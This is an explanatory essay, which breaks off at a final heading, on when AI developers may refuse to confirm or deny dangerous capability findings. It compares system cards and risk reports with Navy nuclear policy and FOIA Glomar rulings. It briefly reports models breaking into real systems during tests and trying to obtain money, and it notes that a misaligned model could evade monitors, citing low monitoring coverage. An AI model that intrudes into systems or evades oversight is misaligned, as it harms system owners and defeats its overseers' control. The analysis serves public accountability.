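# When AI developers may justifiably neither confirm nor deny dangerous capability findings

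## What does it mean to neither confirm nor deny a dangerous finding?

To neither confirm nor deny something is to refuse to say whether it exists or happened, in words that would be the same either way. Governments have long answered questions about weapons and secret programmes this way, and the companies that develop the most capable AI models now face the same choice. They test their models for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into well-defended computers, and some tests come back positive. A dangerous capability finding is evidence of such an ability, whether from a test or from something a model did outside testing. Publishing a finding can warn the people at risk and let outsiders check what the company is doing about it, but it can also show an attacker where to look. Much of the argument is about how much detail to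 publish. A narrower and harder question is when a developer may decline even to say that a finding exists.

Suppose a reporter learns that a company has an unreleased model and asks the press office whether the model can design a pathogen. The company has run its tests, so someone there knows the answer, or at least as much of it as the tests revealed.

### What the developer knows

Testers have three main methods, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). In automated assessments, the model works through set tasks at scale, with little human supervision. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. Human uplift trials measure how much better people do at a task with the model than with whatever else they could use.

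Anthropic reported all three kinds of evidence in its system card (the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026. For several tests it used an earlier version of the model with the safeguards removed, because refusals lower a model's score even when it is capable of answering. On two long tasks about acquiring a pathogen, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic had set as the level worth noting. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions written by PhD-level virologists, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. Experts also rated the model's help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists compared it to a knowledgeable expert, and a third chemist rated it 0.

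Anthropic compares results like these with two thresholds for whether a model can help make a weapon. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapon. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would need to make a new kind. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 did not cross the higher threshold. It found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether the model had crossed the lower one, and applied the safeguards as though it had. Mowshowitz (2026), reviewing the next model's card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the higher threshold was still uncrossed but wanted to know what number would have crossed it.

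The reporter has asked a yes-or-no question, but the company's finding consists of many scores and a judgement. Sometimes the honest reply is that the company does not know. This differs from declining to answer, and using the same vague words for both causes much confusion.

### The possible answers

The company can confirm the finding. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026), Anthropic did so about as plainly as any developer has, writing that its own assessments showed that Fable 5 could provide "significant uplift" to someone developing a biological weapon.

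It can say no, as Reflection, another developer, did in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) after a small trial in which novices tried to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. The trial compared the help they got from a pre-launch version of Beam and from Kimi K3, an existing model. Reflection concluded that neither gave novices material help, but acknowledged the small sample, a significant outlier and the restriction to one pathogen. The trial also involved no laboratory work. A trial that small can easily miss a real effect, so even a candid no leaves the reporter with some doubt.

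The partial answer lies between these. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, about an unreleased model called Astra. Based on expert assessments and tests over the previous few days, OpenAI had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. Under the company's own risk framework, a model is Critical if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems with no human guiding it. OpenAI had used similar wording about biology in the system card for an earlier product, *ChatGPT agent*. It wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, but that it would treat the model as though it could, as a precaution.

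A company may also answer late. When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, four weeks after the first notice, its *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. A delay differs from a refusal only if the company eventually answers, and the reporter can hold it to answering much more easily if the company names a date or an event, such as the model's release, by which it will do so.

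A developer can also publish a report with passages visibly redacted. In August, Anthropic published a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026), its argument about how much danger its models pose, with sections on the scope of the redactions and on the report's coverage of unreleased models. Readers can see that something was withheld, and they can often tell roughly what it concerns from the heading above it.

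The press office may also never reply. The reporter then cannot tell whether the developer has a policy of not answering or the office has too many emails to answer.

To neither confirm nor deny is to reply, and to make the refusal the reply: "We do not say whether our unreleased models have particular dangerous capabilities." What makes this more than a polite silence is that the company must give the same reply when the tests found nothing. The US Navy's rules on requests for records spell out why, in a 1998 text that *neither confirm nor deny / Glomar response* (2025), an entry on the website Wordorigins, reproduces. If officials answered "no record" whenever there was no record, and refused to answer whenever there was one, every refusal would be a confirmation. (The same text calls the reply a "refusal to neither confirm nor deny", which taken literally is a promise to answer.)

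This means the developer of a harmless model has to give up an easy, reassuring "no" to protect another answer that it may or may not have to give later.

### Refusing, lying and misleading

Suppose the tests came back positive and the press officer, knowing this, says no. That is a lie on any ordinary definition, because she asserts something she believes is false so that the reporter will believe it. If she says "We neither confirm nor deny it," she asserts nothing about the model. She directly conveys only that the company will not answer, which is true. A false denial also leaves the reporter with a wrong belief and no reason to keep looking, whereas after a refusal the reporter knows the question is still open and can ask someone else.

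But a company can easily cross this line by accident, usually in the reason it gives for refusing. "We never comment on unreleased models" is false if the company commented on one last month. OpenAI could not truthfully have given that reason after its August notice about Astra. "We don't know yet" is also a lie if the company does know.

A refusal can also mislead without stating anything false. Many people take it as a yes, and a company with an unremarkable model may welcome that, since a rumour of frightening power also makes the product sound impressive. Other people take it as a no, particularly when the refusal is part of a reassuring statement about how seriously the company takes safety. In either case, the company has let people form a false belief that it could have foreseen. This is less than a lie, because people drew the conclusion themselves, but a company that chose its words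 to encourage that conclusion is still responsible for it.

### The phrase, and the ships

The earliest example in the *neither confirm nor deny / Glomar response* entry already includes a complaint about how people interpret refusals. On 1 May 1828, the editor of Philadelphia's *National Gazette and Literary Register*, who knew something about allegations that President John Quincy Adams and Senator Daniel Webster had acted corruptly, wrote that he "neither confirms nor denies" them and would not reason with people who "consider silence as assent". The phrase therefore predates the CIA, which popular accounts often credit with inventing it during the Cold War. The legal name for such a reply, a Glomar response, does come from a ship that the CIA used to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine.

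The best-documented use of the phrase concerns nuclear weapons on American warships. Hans Kristensen's *The Neither Confirm Nor Deny Policy* (Nuclear Brief, 2006) traces the policy back nearly fifty years and quotes the Navy's order at the time, which forbade personnel to reveal the "presence or absence" of nuclear weapons on any particular ship. Sailors on a ship without nuclear weapons could not say so, because if they could, silence from other crews would reveal that their ships carried them. The official reasons were to strengthen deterrence and to protect ships and bases from sabotage. Kristensen thinks the real use was diplomatic. Several allies had laws or policies against nuclear weapons on their territory but also wanted close ties with Washington, and the policy let their governments overlook possible violations.

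New Zealand stopped doing so after David Lange's Labour government, elected in July 1984, decided to ban ships that carried nuclear weapons or ran on nuclear power. As NZHistory's *USS Buchanan refused entry to New Zealand* recounts, the Americans tested the ban by requesting a visit for the *Buchanan*, a destroyer that was unlikely to have nuclear weapons aboard. "Near-uncertainty was not now enough for us," Lange recalled. His government refused the visit on 4 February 1985. Within days Washington cut its visible intelligence and military ties with New Zealand, and it later withdrew its security guarantee. The Americans might have avoided all this by saying that the *Buchanan* carried no nuclear weapons, but that would have invited the same question about the next ship.

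Nobody would tell New Zealand's intelligence analysts whether visiting American ships carried nuclear weapons, so they estimated how many could. According to *‘Nine of ten visiting ships nuclear-capable’*, a newspaper report from January 1986, they counted 150 American ships that had visited since 1960 and considered 96 of them nuclear-capable, including 35 of the 41 that came between 1976 and mid-1984. The main weapons systems in question normally carried conventional warheads but could take nuclear ones, so the estimate showed little more than which ships might have been nuclear-armed.

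The policy continued after its original circumstances had changed. In 1992 the United States announced that it had removed all tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, but Kristensen noted that in 2006 the Navy renewed its order not to discuss their presence or absence. *US will 'refuse to confirm or deny' if nukes on ship* (Newshub, 2016) reports that when New Zealand invited an American ship to its navy's 75th anniversary, the US ambassador insisted that the policy would not change for the visit. During these decades the refusal concealed very little, since the general answer was public. That may change, as Larsen and Wirtz (2025) point to plans to put a nuclear cruise missile back into the fleet. In *Neither Confirm Nor Deny*, they ask whether the Navy should now change what it says.

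### What a developer keeps back, and from whom

The Navy had one fact to protect per ship, but a finding about an AI model has several parts, and a developer can withhold each separately. In the reporter's pathogen example, the existence of the finding is just the fact that tests showed the model could design one. The content is which pathogen it could design, how good the design was, and which steps the model could do alone. The method is how the testers got that result, including their prompts, the tools they gave the model and the safeguards they switched off.

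A refusal to confirm or deny hides whether a finding exists. Admitting to a finding but withholding the details is milder, because outsiders know there is something to ask about. In December 2026, for example, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that both had found weaknesses in internet cryptography and had told the US government, but named no algorithms and withheld the methods. A developer can also withhold part of a method in an otherwise open report. In its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta names several of its biology tests and then mentions "private evaluations" of work that maps directly onto harmful biological agents. Readers learn that these tests exist and roughly what they are for, but don't see the questions.

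The pathogen result is a hazardous test result, and the company may be the only party that knows about it. When a model has already caused an incident, for instance by breaking into somebody's computers, there is a victim who may have noticed and who has some claim to an explanation. OpenAI's August notice gave a guarded answer about Astra's test results but flatly denied that the model had a part in one such incident, saying Astra "was not involved in exploiting Hugging Face", a platform for sharing AI models. A breach of the company's own security is a third case. If a thief has copied a model, refusing to confirm or deny the theft can keep him from learning whether the company has noticed, but it also withholds news of the theft from customers and everyone else.

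Who is asking matters just as much. The reporter asks on behalf of the public, so whatever the company tells her it tells everyone, including any would-be attacker. Affected parties, such as the owner of a system that a model broke into, need enough information to protect themselves. A government may have powers and secure channels that the public lacks, and sometimes, as in New Zealand, it needs an answer before it can apply its own policy. Outside evaluators, organisations independent of the developer that test its models or review its evidence, cannot do their work without access. METR (2026), one such evaluator, recorded its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and published them on 9 November. It had access to the model, Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. In a separate report, METR identified the same version of the model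 only as "Model 3 Early".

A company can therefore refuse to answer a reporter while answering METR without contradicting itself. To judge whether a developer may refuse, we need to know who is asking.

### How true information does harm

All of this assumes that a true statement can be dangerous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) named this idea in *Information Hazards*. He defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. He catalogued a few dozen types, four of which matter for AI findings.

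A data hazard comes from specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear bomb. An idea hazard can arise without such detail. Bostrom's example is the idea of using fission to make a bomb, which may be all a well-prepared developer needs. Just showing that something is possible can make others more likely to attempt it and succeed. An attention hazard arises even when the information is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many options to search through, and a warning about one of them shortens the search.

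In the pathogen case, the data hazards are the pathogen's sequence and the method for making it. Announcing only that a model can design a pathogen reveals neither, so any danger must come from giving attackers the idea or drawing their attention to it. How serious that danger is depends on what attackers already believe. Bostrom does not judge how common or severe such harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of openness, so his catalogue of them cannot by itself justify refusing to confirm or deny a finding.

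Bostrom's signalling hazard concerns what an action reveals about the person who performs it. He gives the example of serious academics who avoid a topic popular with cranks for fear of looking like cranks themselves. A refusal to answer can likewise reveal that the company has something to hide. Bostrom also argues that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable and put more effort into it. He cites *Spycatcher*, a book by Peter Wright that he considers rather dull, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

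## What do AI developers now publish about dangerous capabilities, and what do they hold back?

Developers tend to publish long documents about dangerous capabilities and leave some information out of them. They rarely refuse outright to confirm or deny a capability. Each of Anthropic's system cards accompanies one release, while its periodic risk reports cover every model the company has at the time. The risk reports do more to limit secrecy, because a company that published only system cards would never have to mention a model it had decided not to release.

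### Biology and autonomy

In biology, Anthropic publishes scores freely and is more careful with details that an attacker could use. For its September card on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic tested whether the model could design DNA fragments that slip past the screening at gene-synthesis companies and then assemble into a dangerous virus. The model met all five grading criteria for one pathogen out of ten. Anthropic published the count but not the pathogen's name, which would have told an attacker which of the ten to try first. In a defensive exercise, where biologists planned how to protect crops from an engineered fungus, it did name the species. (Anthropic also doubts that the DNA test shows whether the designs would work biologically, and plans to drop it.)

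A system card can run to 200 pages and still leave the verdict unclear. In the summary of one such card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 "has CB-1 capabilities", which would put it over the lower of the company's two weapons thresholds, but the company was less sure in the main text. Outside researchers have started to review how open and verifiable the reporting in these cards is, without evaluating the models themselves. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, written at a Norwegian centre, compares an earlier Anthropic card with four older ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google.

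Some developers may have had little to publish. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) lists a human trial on bioweapons for only one of seven developers, Anthropic. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to plan how to acquire a bioweapon. Some groups had only the internet, and others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The institute entered "None" for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and three others. An outsider cannot tell from such an entry whether a company ran no trial or ran one and didn't disclose it.

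Tests of autonomy, meaning a model's ability to work for long stretches without supervision, have become hard to interpret. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's automated research tests that the tests could no longer rule out the level of ability the company was watching for. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff instead. It reported in the model's system card that none of them believed the model could, with better tools, replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Later in the card, it explained that three of the 16 had first said this was likely and two had said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted all five and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection.

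That may well be right, but employees may also feel some pressure when their employer asks them to explain an inconvenient answer. Readers can consider this possibility only because Anthropic published the first set of answers. Anthropic also supplied unpublished details of how it had followed up with survey participants for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

### Nuclear results

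Anthropic has come closest to a standing refusal on nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) described the company's tests with the US government. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, assesses the models. A month before the article appeared, President Biden had called on the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI in classified settings.

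Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes one product of this work, a filter that spots worrying nuclear questions. The NNSA drew up a list of warning signs at a classification level that let it share them with Anthropic. Anthropic built the filter from the list, tested it on hundreds of invented prompts, and sent the results to the NNSA to check. The public therefore knows a fair amount about how Anthropic made the filter, but almost nothing about what nuclear information the models can provide.

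In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic said that it did not run its own tests for nuclear risks or publish the results of those run by the US National Nuclear Security Administration. Anthropic thus confirmed the testing but neither confirmed nor denied a dangerous finding. It could have made the same statement whether or not the model had dangerous nuclear knowledge. Secrecy law may leave the company little choice about withholding the results.

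Later cards became less explicit. The card for Opus 4.6 still listed nuclear risks in its contents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, published in May, summarised the tests under the company's safety policy as covering chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and misalignment (a model acting against what its developers intend). By September the contents of the Mythos 5.1 card had no nuclear section. Readers cannot tell from this whether the tests had stopped or were just not mentioned. The old refusal was more useful, because readers could at least learn from it that someone was testing for nuclear risks.

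### Astra

Anthropic's policy had no formal danger threshold for cybersecurity as of February 2026, so the company could publish scores without saying whether a model had reached a dangerous level. OpenAI's framework has a Critical threshold, so the company had to give a clearer answer. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, two days before the model's release, replaced OpenAI's guarded August notice with a plain statement that Astra had reached the threshold, the first of the company's models to do so.

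OpenAI published a good deal of evidence about Astra's ability to exploit software flaws. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have appeared in the model's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious and more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During this test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led work, it built an attack on a well-protected browser that ran commands on the host computer as soon as the browser opened a web page. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

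OpenAI did not name the browser or the operating system in the expert tests. It was still reporting the two new flaws from the V8 test to the software's maintainers, and it published no technical details of them. But by naming V8, it gave attackers a fair idea of where to look.

OpenAI was also fairly open about its safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, and OpenAI has further layers of protection for requests the model doesn't refuse. The company at first limited Astra's strongest cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and it warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI's vice-president of research, Amelia Glaese, described the finding about Astra's cyber abilities to reporters the same day, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

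OpenAI spoke in August, before it was sure, because it thought the public and the safety and security communities should know about a possible shift in capabilities. It was also following the precedent it set in June 2025, when it announced that its models were approaching its High threshold in biology.

### The August risk report

Two weeks before the Astra announcement, Anthropic disclosed information that outsiders had little chance of discovering, including the existence of an unreleased model it called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had no plan to release the model but was not slowing development broadly. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reported that Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3% on a test of diagnosing problems that Anthropic's own researchers had once had to solve.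 Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%.

Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic might keep such a model in-house because it was specialised for the company's own work, too dangerous to release, or likely to speed up competitors. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Model 2 had not gone through the full set of pre-release tests, so Anthropic may have had no findings to disclose about some dangerous capabilities.

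That article's headline refers to the other disclosure. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological-weapons help did not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging, so nobody could review the exchanges without going back to the raw transcripts.

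Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message the contractors had sent. Sonnet marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate safety testing, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 of the deliberate tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations had possible harmful uses as well as legitimate ones. Anthropic concluded that real harm was very unlikely, but that it probably had other similar gaps it did not know about.

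The gap had been closed for four months when the public read about it, so no attacker could use it. The news could still prompt other developers to look for the same fault, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for publishing. Anthropic also had to correct its previous risk report. In February, with the filters still off, it had rated the risk "very low", and it now says that the rating should have been "low". It had overlooked the contractor platforms as a source of risk, so the February report could be wrong without anyone concealing anything.

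The yes-or-no verdicts in these reports also depend on wording that the company controls. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover a model that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, but now covers one that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The August report said that Anthropic's models may provide significant help but do not meet the new threshold. A reader who saw only the verdict would not learn that the models may provide significant help.

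### What the black bars cover

Anthropic withheld one incident from the August report completely. The public knows this mostly because the company had Claude review the draft, with access to internal messages, documents and code, and published the review. Claude wrote that the missing incident was one of the most informative about whether the models were behaving as intended, and that Anthropic could have published it in a more abstract form. Anthropic called Claude's criticisms fair but published the report with the incident still redacted. The review is good evidence that Anthropic left out something significant, but weak evidence that the redaction was reasonable, because the company chose its own product as the critic.

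Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 says that the company removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, and text that would reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit to justify it. A reader cannot tell which reason applies to a given redaction. This matters because protecting a trade secret is a much weaker reason to keep people ignorant of a danger than withholding instructions for making a weapon. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists one appendix in the table of contents only as "[Appendix redacted]", so even the appendix's subject is secret.

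Anthropic gave METR all the text redacted from its *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025), and METR commented on whether the redactions were appropriate. In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic promised to show the redacted text to "some external reviewers" but did not name them.

### Saying more about unreleased models

Developers could say more about models they use only internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that they state how an internal model is related to the public ones, how it scores on a few tests of AI research, and broadly where its capabilities differ, including any sudden jump in its ability to carry out cyberattacks. The paper also proposes that they describe how the company uses the model, what safeguards it has and who has access.

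The drawbacks they see in reporting capability information are mostly commercial. A competitor might learn about a new training run early, or might speed up its own work on hearing that a rival had pulled ahead. Running the tests also takes effort. They don't list the risk of helping an attacker, though the tests they have in mind measure AI research and programming rather than weapons.

Developers worry more about attackers when they disclose safeguards, because someone who knows how a company monitors its models can try to avoid the monitors, and so can a misaligned model. Anthropic has accepted some of this risk. In the August report, it gave the share of internal traffic that its monitors check, which was as low as 0.2% for one category.

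Charnock and colleagues would have developers handle most of the conflicts by giving summaries to the public and details to auditors and regulators, in some cases releasing the details to everyone after a short delay. They concede that a developer could still be embarrassed if a regulator dislikes what it reads. That is hardly a reason for secrecy, because this kind of scrutiny is one of the main purposes of having a regulator.

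### What the companies have promised

The companies' written promises leave them a lot of discretion over what to disclose. Anthropic commits to testing its models against its danger thresholds and publishing the findings. In the 2025 version of its policy, it also promised to notify the US government if a model needed more than its basic level of protection. OpenAI promised in its 2025 framework to publish test results for major releases, with redactions where safety or intellectual property required them. Astra had not yet been released in August, so OpenAI's first notice went further than that promise. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that it aimed to inform government authorities if a model reached a critical level and posed a serious unmitigated risk to the public. Meta said it planned to keep sharing relevant information through model cards and research papers.

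*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The paper found that Google's promise to share information lets Google decide what that information contains. Much of the other wording it examined was similar, with companies promising to do important things "as appropriate". The scores measure only what companies wrote, and a company can behave better or worse than its framework.

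A company that has promised to share whatever it thinks appropriate can usually stay silent without breaking its promise. The law may make this problem worse. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which gives the developer a reason to keep the framework vague.

### Hiding bad news, or advertising danger

Some critics suspect that developers keep their worst results secret. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during tests, *Anthropic follow up letter* by Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, listed questions that the company had not fully answered. These included whether the three incidents it had reported were the only ones, and how close a model had come to obtaining money it was trying to get. Mowshowitz thought somewhat better of Anthropic after reading its August report,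 but only on the assumption that the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

The other suspicion is that developers exaggerate the danger to make their products sound impressive, then cite it as a reason not to let anyone check their claims. This suspicion intensified over Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, dated 7 April, described a "striking leap" in the model's scores. Anthropic withheld the model from general release and launched Project Glasswing, a joint effort with other organisations to secure critical software.

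Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that Anthropic had not compared the model with existing automated security tools or said how often it raised false alarms. She said that without even a limited release for independent evaluation, the restriction "simply obscures experts' abilities to independently validate their claims". Another expert in the same article thought the claims were substantial and not "security theatre".

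Khlaaf makes a good point about false alarms. A tool that reports a thousand flaws, most of them imaginary, can waste more of a defender's time than it saves. The Next Web later reported that Project Glasswing had found 10,000 critical flaws in a month, which makes it hard to believe that Anthropic had invented the capability, but that count does not establish the missing error rate. The later general release of Fable 5 did not let outsiders fully check the capability either. As the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains, Fable 5 is the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5 with more blocking added, so members of the public who test it will often be testing the blocks. Anthropic could have kept Mythos Preview from the public and still let independent experts measure its error rate and publish the result.

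Commercial motives push developers in different directions. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* describes both companies preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives them reason to seem powerful to investors and careful to regulators. On the day OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold, Anthropic was advertising that its new models would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often.

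The record shows that developers will confirm a grave finding, and sometimes an embarrassing failure, when they could have kept quiet. It gives much less reason to trust their conclusions, which outsiders often cannot check, or to assume that the published failures are the worst ones. Disclosure is also uneven, since The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable to Anthropic's August report about its own safeguards. Perhaps the rivals' filters never failed, or the rivals have not looked for failures.

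## When may a government agency refuse to say whether records exist?

An outsider who suspects an AI developer of hiding its worst results can write to the company, as Casar did, and hope for a full answer, but one who suspects a US government agency of hiding information can take it to court. Agencies have therefore had to defend their refusals for fifty years, and judges have had to explain which refusals they accept. These rulings are a useful starting point for judging developers, although the judges had a very different kind of organisation in mind.

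### The Freedom of Information Act and a sunken submarine

Under the Freedom of Information Act, which Congress passed in 1966, anyone can ask a federal agency for its records. The agency must normally search for them and release them unless they fall under one of nine exemptions. Exemption 1 covers classified information, Exemption 3 covers information that another statute keeps secret, and others cover personal privacy, law enforcement and business information. A requester who thinks an agency has withheld too much can sue, and the agency must then justify the withholding, usually with sworn statements and a list of the withheld documents. Such a list would reveal that the documents exist, so an agency that gives a Glomar response does not produce one.

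The first Glomar response arose from the CIA's secret effort to salvage a Soviet submarine that sank in the Pacific in March 1968 with nuclear missiles aboard. The Office of Government Information Services' *NCND/Glomar* (2024) recounts that American intelligence found the wreck, which the Soviet navy had been unable to locate. The CIA had the billionaire Howard Hughes pretend that the salvage ship, the Hughes Glomar Explorer, would collect minerals from the ocean floor, and the salvage began in June 1974. Burglars later stole papers about the arrangement from Hughes' office, and the story reached the press in February 1975 despite the CIA's efforts to stop it.

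On 19 March 1975, the day the *New York Times* put the salvage on its front page, President Ford met his advisers to decide how to respond. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger wanted to confirm the story because he considered the salvage "a major American accomplishment", according to the blog Unredacted (2012), which describes the declassified record of the meeting.

Harriet Phillippi, a journalist, asked the CIA for all records of its efforts to persuade journalists not to publish stories about the submarine. (vLex's *Phillippi v. CIA*, a later ruling in the same dispute, identifies her as the Washington correspondent of *Rolling Stone*.) The CIA would neither confirm nor deny that it had any. When she sued, the trial judge read two sealed affidavits, which her lawyer could not see, and ruled for the agency.

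The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, reversed that decision. Phillippi accepted that the government might sometimes have the right to refuse, so Wright (1976), in *Phillippi v. Central Intelligence Agency*, decided only how an agency must defend a refusal. The agency must first give the court a public affidavit explaining its reasons "in as much detail as is possible". The requester can then challenge those reasons and question the agency about them. The judge should look at secret evidence only after that, and only if necessary. Wright wanted this order because a judge who reads secret evidence alone has no help from anyone with an interest in finding its weak points.

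Judge MacKinnon dissented because he thought the CIA needed only to cite a statute that exempted it from any law requiring it to disclose what its staff do. He worried that the majority would make the agency disclose secrets in order to protect them. This is a fair worry about any demand for detailed reasons, but the majority had asked only for as much detail as the agency could safely give.

By then the government had disclosed in a tax case in Los Angeles that it owned the ship, so it could no longer refuse to confirm any involvement. In a related case in 1981, according to Justia, it defended a narrower secret, arguing that the public might still not know the mission's true purpose despite all the publicity. In 1992, the CIA acknowledged that it had found human remains aboard the submarine (Bennett, 2024).

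### What the agency has to show

Later judges allowed an agency to refuse to confirm or deny that records exist only if the answer itself would cause a harm that one of the exemptions covers. Secret contents alone do not justify a refusal, because the agency could admit to having the records and withhold what they contain. The agency must show the harm in a reasonably specific affidavit, which judges can reject if there is contrary evidence or a sign of bad faith. In national security cases, however, judges give the affidavit "substantial weight" and accept it if the explanation seems "logical" or "plausible". An agency can no longer refuse once it has officially acknowledged the fact in question.

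Henderson (2007) gives the standard account of this test in *Wolf v. Central Intelligence Agency*. Paul Wolf, a historical researcher, had asked the CIA for all its records on Jorge Eliécer Gaitán, a Colombian politician assassinated in Bogotá in 1948. A CIA official explained that confirming that records existed could expose Gaitán as a source or a target. Other sources might then doubt that the agency would protect them, foreign intelligence services would learn where it concentrated its limited resources, and a friendly government might take offence. Henderson found this plausible even though Gaitán had been dead for half a century.

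But Wolf had found testimony from 1948 in which the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, read Congress excerpts from CIA dispatches, some of which mentioned Gaitán. Riots had followed the assassination, and Congress had summoned Hillenkoetter to explain why the CIA had apparently failed to predict them. He read the excerpts to show that it had predicted them. An earlier disclosure counts as an official acknowledgment if it is at least as specific as the information the requester wants, matches it, and was made through an official and documented channel. Hillenkoetter's testimony met all three conditions, so in 2007 the CIA lost the right to refuse to say whether it had the dispatches he had quoted. It could still refuse to say whether it had others, and it could still argue that the contents of the acknowledged ones were exempt.

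An agency can also lose in court if its officials have said enough publicly to make the refusal implausible. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked the CIA for records about killings by drone, and the agency replied that confirming or denying it had any would reveal whether it had an "intelligence interest" in drone strikes. By the time the appeal was heard, President Obama had discussed the strikes in an online interview, and his counterterrorism adviser had defended them in a speech. While CIA director, Leon Panetta had called them "the only game in town" for disrupting al-Qaeda's leadership and said they were very precise.

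None of these officials had said that the CIA had documents about drones. But Garland (2013) pointed out in *American Civil Liberties Union v. Central Intelligence Agency* that Panetta could hardly have judged the strikes' precision without a single document. He refused to endorse "a fiction of deniability that no reasonable person would regard as plausible". During the appeal, the CIA had admitted in another case that it had some documents on the subject.

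Garland also discussed how an agency can respond when it may not refuse to say whether it has records. It can give what the CIA called a "no number, no list" response, admitting that it has records but declining to count or describe them. It can describe broad categories, or list some records and refuse to confirm or deny others. The ACLU gained little in practice from its victory, because three years later the same court upheld the withholding of every record the CIA had acknowledged.

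The murder of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018 led to a harder case. Under a 2015 directive, any US intelligence agency that learns of a specific plan to kill or kidnap someone must warn the intended victim and keep records of what it did. The Committee to Protect Journalists asked four agencies for their records on warning Khashoggi, and all four refused to say whether they had any. Confirming that records existed would show that the agencies had picked up the plot, and perhaps reveal to the plotters which of their conversations had been overheard, while denying it would expose a gap in the agencies' intelligence gathering.

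The Committee pointed out that a State Department spokesman had already said the United States had no advance knowledge of Khashoggi's disappearance. Katsas (2021) wrote in *Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University v. CIA* that this statement did not bind the intelligence agencies. An agency loses its right to refuse only through its own statements or those of someone above it, such as the President. Foreign governments can dismiss another department's remark as mistaken, but would treat the CIA's own statement as conclusive. Katsas also accepted the Navy's old reasoning that a refusal works only if the agency gives the same one whether or not the records exist.

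For classified information, the judges asked only whether the predicted harm was plausible. They did not weigh the public's interest in knowing whether the agencies had done their duty to a man who was then murdered. When a refusal is meant to protect personal privacy, however, the Office of Government Information Services explains that a requester can overcome it by showing that the public's interest in how an agency behaves outweighs the person's privacy.

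### Google and the NSA

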